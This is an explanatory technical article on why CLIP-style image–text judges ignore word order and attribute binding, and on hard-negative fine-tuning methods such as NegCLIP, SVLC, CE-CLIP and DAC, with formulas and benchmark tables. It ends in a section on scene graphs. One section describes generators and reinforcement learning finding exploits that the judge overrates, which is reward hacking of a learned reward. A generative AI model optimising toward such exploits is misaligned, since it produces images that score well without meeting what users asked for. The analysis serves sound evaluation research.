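# Hard-negative contrastive training of image–text judges, and whether its gains survive a generator that searches for errors

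## Image–text judges, compositional errors and search

An image–text judge is a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. People use these judges to search picture libraries, clean training data and steer generators, the models that produce images from text prompts. It is well documented that the judges' scores reflect which things a text mentions but often not how the text combines them. A judge may therefore score a picture of a blue cup on a red table about as highly for "a red cup on a blue table" as for its true description. A common remedy is to train the judge further on hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images that differ from the right one in a small way that changes the meaning. This usually raises benchmark scores, but it is much less clear how well the retrained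 judge performs when a generator searches for images that it overrates.

### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder *f* turns an image *x* into a vector, a text encoder *g* turns a caption *c* into a vector of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,c)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(c)\rVert}$$

CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately. This saves computation, since one can compute the vectors for a million images once and compare them with any new caption later. However, whatever a caption expresses through its structure can affect the score only through the product of the two vectors.

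Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. At each step they took a batch of *N* pairs, computed all *N*² scores, and adjusted the encoders so that the *N* true pairs scored high and the mismatched ones low. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x_i,c_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x_j,c_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

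The left-hand term measures how well the model picks out the caption that belongs to image *i* from the *N* captions, and the right-hand term measures how well it picks out the image that belongs to caption *i* from the *N* images. The contrastive loss is called "symmetric" because it covers both directions. The temperature τ, which the model also learns during training, sets how sharply differences in score count. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs and kept τ from falling below 0.01.

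They chose this matching task because it made training more efficient. Their first model predicted captions word by word, and it learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only a bag of words (the caption's words without their order). Replacing prediction with matching, while keeping the bag-of-words encoding, made learning another four times more efficient. So the original paper already contained a hint that word order matters little for doing well at this kind of training.

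### The horse and the grass

A judge with compositional blindness scores a caption by which things are present and ignores how attributes, relations and word order bind them. Given a photograph of a horse grazing, it has no basis for choosing between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", because both captions contain the same words. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), the source of this example, reports that BLIP, a widely used vision-language model, chose the second caption with 81% probability.

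ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) is a benchmark that measures the problem at scale, with more than 50,000 cases in four tasks. Each Visual Genome Relation case pairs a photograph cropped to two objects with a caption and its reversal, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". The task has 23,937 cases over 48 relations and excludes symmetric ones like "next to", because the reversed caption would also be true. Visual Genome Attribution has 28,748 cases in which two attributes are swapped, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". COCO Order and Flickr30k Order, which draw on two standard collections of captioned photographs, offer the original caption and four scrambled versions of it.

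| Task | Captions offered | Chance | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome Relation | 2 | 50% | 59% | 59% |
| Visual Genome Attribution | 2 | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| COCO Order | 5 | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Flickr30k Order | 5 | 20% | 59% | 37% |

The paper's text gives CLIP's accuracy on relations as 63%, but its tables give 59% and list 63% for a copy fine-tuned without hard negatives. Either figure overstates CLIP's accuracy across all the cases, because it weights every relation equally. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up about two thirds of the cases, CLIP scored 49%. BLIP did somewhat better on spatial relations (66%) than on verbs (56%), while CLIP did somewhat worse on spatial relations (56%) than on verbs (61%). Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that the models have "little to no preference" for well-formed sentences. That is too strong for CLIP, which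 picks the intact caption two to three times as often as chance, though a reader who understood the sentences would almost always pick it.

### Why the loss permits it

CLIP had done well for over a year on retrieval, the standard test in which a model finds the right caption for an image among thousands. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked whether a model needs to understand composition to do well on this test. They repeated it with the word order of the captions scrambled, and separately with the images cut into pieces and shuffled. The table gives the percentage of images for which the top-ranked caption was correct.

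| Test material | CLIP, COCO | BLIP, COCO | CLIP, Flickr30k | BLIP, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 50.3 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 97.2 |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 91.9 |
| All words shuffled | 34.1 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 90.2 |
| Images shuffled in nine patches | 28.4 | 59.4 | 55.9 | 87.5 |

The paper calls these losses marginal, but CLIP loses a third of its correct answers on COCO when all the words in the captions are shuffled. Most of its ability clearly survives, though, since a random guess among the captions of 5,000 images would almost never be right. The row for shuffled nouns and adjectives is the most relevant to composition, because this shuffling can reassign the colours and objects in a caption such as "a blue ball behind a green chair". CLIP keeps five sixths of its score in that row. Some of the remaining drop may also occur because CLIP was trained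 on ordinary captions and scrambled text is unlike them.

Since the contrastive loss is itself a retrieval task, the same shortcut works in training. When the grazing horse is in a batch, the wrong captions in the loss's denominator all come from other images, and hardly any of them will mention both a horse and grass. A judge that only checks for the two nouns therefore already ranks the right caption first. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.2 in cosine similarity over each of the other 32,767 captions brings that image's caption-choice term below 0.0001, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If the reversed caption is added to the denominator, a judge that ignores word order gives it exactly the same score as the true one, so the term cannot fall below log 2, about 0.69, however well the judge recognises objects. NegCLIP, the repair that Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose, is based on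 this idea.

They offer the explanation as a hypothesis, and later work has given it formal support. In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions about how image–text pairs arise, some text encoders reach the optimum of the training objective yet cannot tell a caption from a version with concepts swapped, replaced or added. The proof shows only that such encoders exist, so whether ordinary training produces one is an empirical question.

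The encoders may capture more about which attribute belongs to which object than the score reflects. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze CLIP and trained linear classifiers on its vectors to name the colour of one object in a scene with two. On rendered scenes of geometric shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the caption vector, where guessing would give 12%. When CLIP's own score was used to choose between the right caption and one with the colours exchanged, it was right only 56% of the time. A control weakens this evidence somewhat, since encoders deliberately built as bags of words still gave 66% from images and 85% from captions. Even so, much of the loss seems to occur when the two vectors are compared, and a repair might fix that without either encoder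 learning anything new.

Other causes probably contribute. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out of captions what seems too obvious to mention. The training text may therefore lack that information. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, compared long captions with the same content split into single statements, and found that difficulty combining the parts explains only some of the errors. Models also get worse at recognising attributes, objects and relations as the number of each grows.

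Larger models still have this problem, at least those with the two-encoder design. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, tested 22 such judges on pairs of nearly identical images that differ by one edit, each with its own caption. A judge passes a case when both correct pairings outscore both incorrect ones, which random scores would achieve 16.7% of the time. The best judge reached 13.9%. Pass rates ran from 17% to 52% when the edit gave one object a new colour, but 21 of the 22 judges passed at most 5.8% of cases when it swapped the colours of two objects. Delisle and Perona take results so far below chance to mean that the judges systematically prefer the wrong assignment. A simpler explanation is that the judges favour one of the two captions regardless of the image, which would make them fail every such case. CLIP has biases of this sort. On another benchmark, it recognises "on"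 as correct 92% of the time and "under" only 22%.

### What judges do for generators

One use of image–text judges is to filter the data on which generators train. *LAION-5B* (2022), a public collection of web images with their captions, excludes every English pair with a CLIP cosine similarity below 0.28. The judge's scores therefore indirectly affect what a generator trained on such a collection learns.

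A more direct use is best-of-*n*: draw *n* images for one prompt and keep the one the judge scores highest,

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}} s(x,c)$$

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's first DALL-E, used *n* = 512 with a contrastive model as judge and described this as a kind of "language-guided search". A search can also adjust the generator's starting noise or follow the gradient of the score, so that each attempt improves on the last instead of being drawn at random.

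Finally, the score can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[s(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

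Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the generator being trained, *p*<sub>ref</sub> is usually the generator before this training, and the KL term, weighted by β, penalises divergence from *p*<sub>ref</sub>. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) still uses CLIP's score as one of its rewards. Newer systems rely on vision-language models that process image and text together. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses four such judges, one of which checks the image against a list of verifiable criteria drawn from the prompt.

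Newer judges still make many compositional errors. Su and colleagues gave each judge one image with a right and a wrong text, so guessing would score 50%. On Winoground, a set of captions that contain the same words in different arrangements, CLIP and three popular judges trained on human preferences scored between 54% and 57%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, scored 83%. HPSv3, a judge made by training that same model on human preferences between images, scored only 67%, so this training removed much of the model's compositional ability.

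### From a fixed test to a search

A benchmark fixes its questions in advance. In each ARO question, the photograph stays the same and the text varies, and accuracy is averaged over cases chosen without regard to the judge's mistakes. Best-of-*n* and the stronger methods keep the prompt the same and vary the image. They are all forms of search, meaning any procedure that looks for images with high scores, and the search determines which images the judge's scores matter for. Those images may include exploits, which the judge scores highly although they do not satisfy the prompt or are plainly defective.

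If one in a hundred of a generator's images for some prompt is an exploit, someone who checks a few at random will probably see none and think the judge sound. In 512 draws, however, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4%. Retraining that makes exploits ten times rarer lowers this to 40%, but a search with ten times as many draws raises it back to 99.4%. These figures are upper limits on the chance that best-of-*n* returns an exploit, since the exploit must also outscore every good image in the set. Reinforcement learning is worse in one respect, because it can make exploits more frequent: each update makes high-scoring images more common, whatever the reason for their score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Strong optimisation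 moves outputs into regions that the judge's training data barely covered, where a high score is no longer a reliable sign that an image meets the real goal.

Early evidence on CLIP is mixed. *LogicRank* (2022) reports an experiment in which CLIP, given large sets of generated images, favoured the same ones for different statements, more or less regardless of the wording. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025), however, describes a generator that improved at counting and attribute binding with CLIP as its reward. It suggests that this works because the training method only compares images within a group, so CLIP only has to rank them roughly correctly. This is reasonable for the images a generator produces at first. But the supporting check covered ten prompts and found that CLIP scores the prompt with the correct count higher, whereas training depends on ranking images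 for a given prompt.

Training on hard negatives could affect the exploits that a search can find in three ways. It might remove them, so that even a much stronger search would find no high-scoring images that fail an independent check, by human raters or by a measuring system not used in the search. It might only make them rarer, so that a small best-of-*n* search finds none but a larger one, or a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning, finds the same mistakes again. Or it might replace them with new ones, if the judge stops confusing who eats whom but begins to overrate images for some other reason, perhaps a cue it learned from the hard negatives. A higher benchmark score is compatible with all three outcomes, and telling them apart requires searching against the retrained judge at increasing strength and having someone inspect the resulting images.

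## Training on altered captions: the NegCLIP procedure

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on captions in which a program had swapped some of the words. Fine-tuning starts from CLIP's trained weights and needs far less data than the original training. NegCLIP is still a two-encoder judge and scores pairs by the same formula as CLIP. Most later methods keep this design and change either the source of the wrong captions or how the loss uses them.

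### Building the batch

NegCLIP trains on the captioned photographs of COCO. The spaCy language-processing library labels the words of each caption by grammatical type, and a script then swaps two elements of the same type: nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. For example, a noun swap can turn "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" into "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water", while a verb swap has the horse drinking the grass. Noun phrases must have at least three words, so that swapping them does not duplicate the noun swaps. A caption can have up to five altered versions, and the procedure draws one at random in each pass through the data. It discards captions with nothing to swap.

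The procedure also adds hard images. Before training, CLIP compares all the photographs and finds the three most similar to each. In each pass, one of the three is added to the batch, along with its own caption and an altered version of that caption. A batch with a horse in a field will therefore usually contain a second, similar scene, so the words "horse" and "field" are no longer enough to tell which caption belongs to which photograph. But the added photograph may not differ from the first in composition. It may also fit the first photograph's caption, in which case the loss penalises a correct match.

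Swapping words can also leave a caption true. "A dog next to a cat" is still true after the two nouns are swapped, and the published NegCLIP training procedure, unlike ARO, does not filter out such symmetric relations.

### The two losses, with one row worked out

A batch of *N* images, neighbours included, comes with *N* true captions *c*<sub>*i*</sub> and *N* altered ones *c*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup>. The judge scores every image against every caption, which gives a matrix with *N* rows and 2*N* columns. The row-wise loss asks the judge to pick each image's own caption out of all 2*N*:

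$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{row}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x_i,c_j)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x_i,c_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The column-wise loss asks it to pick the right image for each true caption, just as in CLIP:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{col}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x_j,c_i)/\tau}}$$

Training minimises the average of the two. The altered captions have no column-wise loss because no image in the batch belongs to them.

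Suppose *N* is 3 and τ is 0.01. The first image shows the grazing horse and the drinking zebra, the second is its neighbour, and the third is unrelated to both. The table gives invented scores for the first image's row from a judge that ignores word order. Each caption's share is its part of the denominator.

| Caption | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water (true) | 0.31 | 49.4% |
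| The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water | 0.31 | 49.4% |
| A brown horse stands behind a wooden fence (neighbour) | 0.27 | 0.9% |
| A wooden horse stands behind a brown fence | 0.26 | 0.3% |
| A man in a red shirt cuts a white cake (unrelated) | 0.12 | 0.0% |
| A man in a white shirt cuts a red cake | 0.12 | 0.0% |

The loss for this row is −log 0.494, or 0.71. Without the three altered captions it would be 0.02. The gradient on each wrong caption's score is proportional to that caption's softmax probability, so nearly all of it falls on the swapped version of the true caption. If training lowers that one score from 0.31 to 0.28, the row's loss drops to 0.07. Such a small change in cosine has a large effect because dividing by τ multiplies it by a hundred.

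This loss depends only on differences within a row, since adding the same amount to all six scores leaves it unchanged. The distinction between rows and columns matters for generators because a search compares many images for one prompt, down a column, while the altered captions enter only the rows.

### What the negatives added

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, for five passes over COCO, using batches of 1,024 on a single consumer graphics card. They chose the learning rate using retrieval accuracy on COCO's validation images rather than ARO scores. In the main text of their 2022 paper, they report that scores rose from 63% to 81% on Visual Genome Relation, 62% to 71% on Visual Genome Attribution, 46% to 86% on COCO Order and 59% to 91% on Flickr30k Order.

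Some of this could come from the extra training on clean captions rather than from the negatives, so the appendix includes a CLIP model fine-tuned in the same way without the negatives. All figures are percentages, and the retrieval rows show how often the top-ranked item was correct.

| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned, no negatives | NegCLIP | Added by negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome Relation | 59 | 63 | 81 | +18 |
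| Visual Genome Attribution | 62 | 65 | 71 | +6 |
| COCO Order | 46 | 36 | 86 | +50 |
| Flickr30k Order | 59 | 50 | 91 | +41 |
| COCO, caption for an image | 50 | 59 | 56 | −3 |
| COCO, image for a caption | 30 | 42 | 41 | −1 |
| Flickr30k, caption for an image | 78 | 83 | 79 | −4 |
| ImageNet classification | 75 | 74 | 72 | −2 |

The negatives account for 18 of the 22 points gained on relations and 6 of the 9 on attributes. On the two order tests they account for more than the whole gain, because ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse at recognising an intact caption. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the swapped captions from that of the neighbouring images, since the control lacks both, and it rests on one training run per model. The paper's conclusion that NegCLIP loses little on ordinary tasks is fair when the baseline is CLIP, but NegCLIP scores three or four points lower than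 the model with ordinary fine-tuning at finding the right caption for an image.

The order tests also resemble the training more closely than the other two tests. Both the order tests and the training use spaCy to rearrange the words of ordinary captions, and one of the four scrambled versions in each test question has its nouns and adjectives shuffled. The gains of 41 and 50 points may come partly from training on similar alterations.

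Accuracy varied widely between relations. It rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing", from 58% to 97% on "holding" and from 52% to 86% on "on", but stayed at 50% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up most of the test cases. Even if NegCLIP were right on every other case, it would score only about 68% across all cases, well below the 81% average that weights each relation equally.

Some relations got worse. "Behind" fell from 56% to 29%, "under" from 64% to 43% and "below" from 56% to 46%. Their opposites improved, with "in front of" rising from 54% to 75%, "on top of" from 43% to 75% and "above" from 48% to 60%. The judge may have learned which object people tend to name first, which would fit this pattern. A rule such as "the thing in the foreground comes first" would get most cases of "in front of" right and most cases of "behind" wrong. Plain fine-tuning had already brought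 "behind" down to 34%, so much of this effect seems to come from the captions themselves, and the negatives did not correct it.

NegCLIP shows no improvement over CLIP on Winoground. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports that each judge chose the right image for both captions in 11.0% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. Winoground also tests common sense and the recognition of small objects, so it doesn't measure composition alone. Still, choosing between images for a given text is closer to what a search does than anything in ARO.

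### Where the wrong captions come from

Swapping words takes little work, but it often produces nonsense, which a judge can learn to reject without looking closely at the image. The alternative is to replace a word with another that would fit the sentence. *Teaching Structured Vision & Language Concepts to Vision & Language Models* (Doveh, Arbelle and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of doing this. Its method is usually called SVLC, after the title.

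The rule-based method uses word lists for colours, materials, sizes, spatial relations and so on. It replaces a listed word in the caption with another from the same list, so that "a big brown dog" becomes "a big yellow dog". The other method hides a noun, verb, adjective or adverb and uses a language model such as BERT, which was trained to fill gaps in text, to predict a replacement. This method needs no lists, so it also covers concepts that nobody thought to include in them.

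Doveh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CC3M, three million images with captions from the web. They tested it on VL-Checklist, where a judge chooses between a true caption and the same caption with one word changed. The last column is average accuracy on 21 classification tasks the judge was not specifically trained for.

| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
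| None (CLIP) | 81.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning without negatives | 80.9 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Word lists | 83.9 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 54.3 |
| Gap filling | 84.4 | 71.6 | 74.8 | 55.6 |
| Both | 85.1 | 73.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 |
| Both, plus paraphrases as correct captions | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 54.8 |

The two sources are about equally good, and combining them is better than using either alone. Word lists did better on colour, material and spatial relations, for which lists are easy to write, and gap filling did better on size. The last row shows the effect of adding paraphrases, written by a language model, that describe the same scene in different words. A judge that relied on the meaning of the captions should handle these easily, yet adding them removed nearly ten points of the gain on relations. Part of that gain may therefore have been sensitivity to wording rather than to meaning.

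Gap filling, like swapping, can produce a new caption that may still be true. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding*, give the example of "the cat is eating the food", which becomes "the cat is eating the hot food". Training on such a pair teaches the judge to lower the score of a caption that may be correct. They instead have an instruction-following language model write the wrong captions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 200 examples for each type of change, and they picked the best 50 by hand. Llama-3.1-8B then followed these examples for about two million captions, under instructions that the meaning must differ. However, the language model never sees the image, so it cannot check whether the new caption is false.

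*TripletCLIP* (Patel, Kusumba and colleagues, 2024) also used a language model to write wrong captions, because it needed sentences that an image generator could illustrate, and rules had produced phrases like "a person riding on four slope". Mistral-7B wrote 13 million captions in three days on eight graphics cards. Its wrong captions are fluent, but they often change more than they need to. In one of the two examples in the prompt, a person in a red helmet on a dirt road becomes a person in a blue helmet on a gravel path. A judge can reject that caption using either "blue" or "gravel" alone, without matching each word to its object.

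When Patel and colleagues trained small models from scratch, the negative captions raised accuracy from 54% to 62% on SugarCrepe, a two-choice test whose designers tried to remove the cues that give wrong captions away. Retrieval and ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. Few studies, however, isolate the effect of the caption writer. Hu and colleagues' method beats NegCLIP by 74.1% to 71.7% on VALSE, a test of counting, actions and other linguistic phenomena, but it also adds three losses, so the gain cannot be credited to the better captions alone.

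### Swaps or replacements

Replaced words are easier than swapped words for a judge with compositional blindness. Such a judge can reject "a big yellow dog" by finding no yellow in the picture, and training on more replacements makes it better at recognising colours. Only a swap keeps the words the same, so that the judge has to use their order. SugarCrepe sorts its questions by the type of change, and Peleg and colleagues tested several of the retrained judges on it. The figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50%.

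| Judge | Change used in training | Added detail | Replaced word | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 72.9 | 80.0 | 62.7 |
| NegCLIP | swaps | 87.6 | 85.4 | 76.5 |
| SVLC | replacements from word lists | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.8 |
| SVLC | word lists and gap filling | 78.4 | 75.8 | 65.4 |

NegCLIP, which was trained only on swaps, improved on all three types of altered caption. The SVLC judges gained less on swaps and scored slightly below CLIP on replacements, even though they had been trained on replacements. This comparison favours NegCLIP, because SugarCrepe uses COCO photographs and NegCLIP was trained on COCO, while SVLC was trained on web images.

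*Contrasting intra-modal and ranking cross-modal hard negatives to enhance visio-linguistic compositional understanding* (Zhang, Awal and Agrawal, 2023) offers a fairer comparison. Its judge, CE-CLIP, was also trained on COCO, but with four wrong captions per image: one noun swap, and one replacement each for an adjective, a verb and a noun. CE-CLIP beat NegCLIP by 2 points on replaced words, 7 on added details and 1.6 on swapped attributes, but scored 2.4 points lower on swapped objects. CE-CLIP also uses extra losses, so the captions are not the only difference between the two. Still, the figures suggest that replacements should be used alongside swaps rather than instead of them.

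Peleg and colleagues found another way to make swaps that usually produce false captions. They join two random photographs side by side, join their captions, and exchange one word from each half. This works because the two photographs have little to do with each other. Any two words of the same grammatical class can be exchanged, including prepositions and numbers, which NegCLIP never swaps.

### Giving the negatives a loss of their own

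NegCLIP lets the altered captions compete with all the others in one denominator. Doveh and colleagues found in 2022 that this did almost nothing in their setting. Relation accuracy on VL-Checklist was 55.2% with the altered captions in the batch loss and 55.5% without any negatives. It reached 78.7% only after they added a separate loss that compares each caption with its own altered version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}+e^{s(x_i,c_i^-)/\tau}}$$

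This is hard to reconcile with NegCLIP's results, but the worked row suggests a reason. The separate loss there would be 0.69, almost the same as the full row's 0.71, because no other caption scored nearly as high as the true and swapped ones. If twenty other captions had tied with the true one, the swapped caption's share would have fallen from 49% to under 5%, and the pressure to lower its score would have fallen too. Such ties are probably more common among CC3M's loose web captions than among COCO's careful ones, so a separate loss seems safer on noisy data.

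Zhang and colleagues kept NegCLIP's batch loss and added two others. In their notation *S* is the cosine similarity divided by τ, either between an image and a caption or between two captions. The intra-modal contrast compares captions only with captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IMC}}=\sum_i\log\sum_{k}e^{S(c_i,c_{i,k}^-)}$$

Here *k* runs over the four altered versions of caption *i*. The text encoder gives a caption and its altered version nearly the same vector, and this loss pushes the two vectors apart. An image's scores for the two captions can never differ by more than the distance between those vectors, and usually differ by much less, so increasing the distance allows a larger difference. But the loss does not involve the image, so it does not ensure that the difference favors the right caption. It also has no threshold beyond which it stops pushing the vectors apart. Zhang and colleagues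 give it a weight of only 0.2.

The cross-modal ranking loss does have such a point. It asks the true caption to beat each altered one by a margin *Th*<sub>*k*</sub>, and is zero once it does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CMR}}=\sum_i\sum_k\max\big(0,\;S(x_i,c_{i,k}^-)-S(x_i,c_i)+Th_k\big)$$

An altered caption is still partly right about the image, and the margin keeps training from pushing its score down indefinitely. A fixed margin is hard to choose, because it may be too demanding at the start of training and too lenient later. CE-CLIP therefore sets the margin for each type of change to the average lead that true captions had at the previous step, up to a ceiling *u*:

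$$Th_k^{t}=\min\Big(u,\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big[S^{t-1}(x_i,c_i)-S^{t-1}(x_i,c_{i,k}^-)\big]\Big)$$

If the average lead for replaced adjectives was 2, a pair with a lead of 0.5 contributes a loss of 1.5 and a pair with a lead of 3 contributes nothing. As the smaller leads grow, the average rises and so does the margin. The ceiling is necessary because the margin could otherwise grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues found that a ceiling of 10 worked best, which is a cosine difference of 0.1 at τ = 0.01. Without a ceiling, the margin for noun swaps rose so fast that it disrupted training. They attribute this to the swapped sentences being implausible and therefore easy to tell apart, which is evidence that the judge can exploit the oddness of swapped captions.

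They measured each loss's contribution on CE-CLIP+, a model of the same size trained on more data (COCO, CC3M and Visual Genome combined).

| Losses | ARO relations | ARO attributes | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 59.3 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Negatives in the batch loss | 81.6 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Batch loss and intra-modal contrast | 82.6 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Batch loss and ranking | 82.3 | 72.6 | 77.8 |
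| All three | 83.6 | 77.1 | 78.4 |

On ARO relations, the simple batch loss accounts for 22 of the 24 points gained. The intra-modal contrast helps most with attributes. On VL-Checklist, both new losses help and account for at least half of the gain.

Their control without negatives shows that the benefit of adding negatives depends on the benchmark. For the version trained on COCO alone, the negatives and new losses account for 21 of the 24 points gained on ARO relations. On VALSE, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 65.3% to 71.8%, and CE-CLIP reached 72.5%. NegCLIP scored 71.6% in the same evaluation, slightly less than the control trained without hard negatives. A method's improvement over the original CLIP can therefore be a poor measure of how much its negatives help.

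### Denser captions

Training on an altered caption can only teach a model about details that the true caption mentions. Web captions mention few, and some barely describe the picture. Doveh, Arbelle and colleagues (2023), in *Dense and Aligned Captions (DAC) Promote Compositional Reasoning in VL Models*, therefore rewrote the captions before altering them. The captioning model BLIP-2 first writes a new caption for each image. In one version, DAC-LLM, a language model then lists what else such a picture would probably show. In the other, DAC-SAM, a segmentation model divides the image into regions and BLIP-2 describes each one. Every caption gets its own altered version.

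Many of the extra captions are wrong, especially those from the language model, which guesses without seeing the image. The loss therefore treats the captions *c*<sub>*i*,*m*</sub> of an image as a bag and adds up their scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bag}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log\frac{\sum_m e^{s(x_i,c_{i,m})/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s(x_i,c_{i,m}^-)/\tau}+\sum_j\sum_m e^{s(x_i,c_{j,m})/\tau}}$$

A few captions that fit well can satisfy this loss, so the judge does not have to raise its score for every false caption. DAC also keeps the ordinary batch loss and the separate pair loss.

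DAC-LLM averaged 85.2% across the three parts of VL-Checklist and the four of ARO, compared with 79.4% for SVLC and 78.0% for NegCLIP. The gain depended on the bag loss. When training instead drew one caption at random from the bag, the average was 78.1%, below the 79.4% that SVLC reached with negatives on the original web captions. Relative to SVLC, DAC-LLM's accuracy rose from 69% to 86% on VL-Checklist relations, but by less than one point each on ARO's relations and attributes.

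### What the retraining costs

Doveh and colleagues report that DAC hardly damages CLIP's general ability. They froze the encoders, trained a new linear classifier on the image vectors for each of 20 datasets, and found average accuracy of 77.4% for DAC-LLM and 79.0% for CLIP. Peleg and colleagues instead used the judges' own scores to match each ImageNet photograph to a class name. CLIP got 63.3%, NegCLIP 60.9%, SVLC with word lists 58.8% and DAC-LLM 51.1%. Both results can be right, because the image vectors can keep their information while the comparison with text gets worse. The second test is the relevant one here because a judge's usefulness depends on that comparison. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) gives examples in which DAC-LLM scores the true caption lower than CLIP does, and scores a harmless rewording below the wrong caption.

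To limit the damage, SVLC and DAC use low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction *AB*, the product of two thin matrices with few parameters. Hu and colleagues instead keep a slowly updated copy of the judge and penalise the trained encoders for moving their vectors away from the copy's. *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality* (2024) attributes the damage to the use of a single vector for a whole image or caption, which captures one-word changes poorly, and applies the hard-negative loss to matches between image patches and words.

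Peleg and colleagues train only the text encoder and use every second step for ordinary CLIP training. Their judges still score between 61.7% and 62.7% on ImageNet. They found that freezing the image encoder worked better than training both encoders. This agrees with the evidence from Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh that CLIP's image vectors already encode which colour belongs to which object. Freezing the image encoder also leaves those vectors unchanged, so if two images have the same vector in CLIP, no prompt can distinguish them in the retrained judge.

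Altered captions can also train models that process image and text together. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) describes SCRAMBLe, a 2025 method by Mishra and colleagues, in which a language model writes wrong captions, a filter discards the easy ones, and Molmo-7B learns to prefer the true caption. The retrained Molmo-7B scored 54.8% on Winoground's strictest measure, which requires every pairing of two images and two captions to be right, compared with 8.0% for NegCLIP and 8.7% for CLIP. Most of that gap probably comes from the stronger model rather than the negatives, since the 2026 paper reports 66.0% for a model that had no such retraining but reasons over a structured description of the scene when it answers.

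## Building negatives from scene graphs

A script that swaps words by grammatical type can leave a caption true or turn it into nonsense, because it identifies which words are adjectives but not what they describe. Several methods therefore convert the caption into a scene graph, a structured record of the objects in a scene, their attributes and the relations between them. They then alter the graph and generate the wrong caption from the altered version.

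### Turning a caption into a graph

A scene graph is a set of short facts. An attribute fact ties a property to an object, as in (hay, is, yellow). A relation fact joins two objects in a fixed order, as in (cows, sit in, hay). Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Structure-CLIP*, use the caption "Black and white cows sit in a pile of yellow hay". To build its graph by hand, list the objects (cows and hay), attach each adjective to its object, and then link the objects. Leaving out the word "pile", this gives four facts:

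- (cows, is, black)
- (cows, is, white)
- (hay, is, yellow)
- (cows, sit in, hay)

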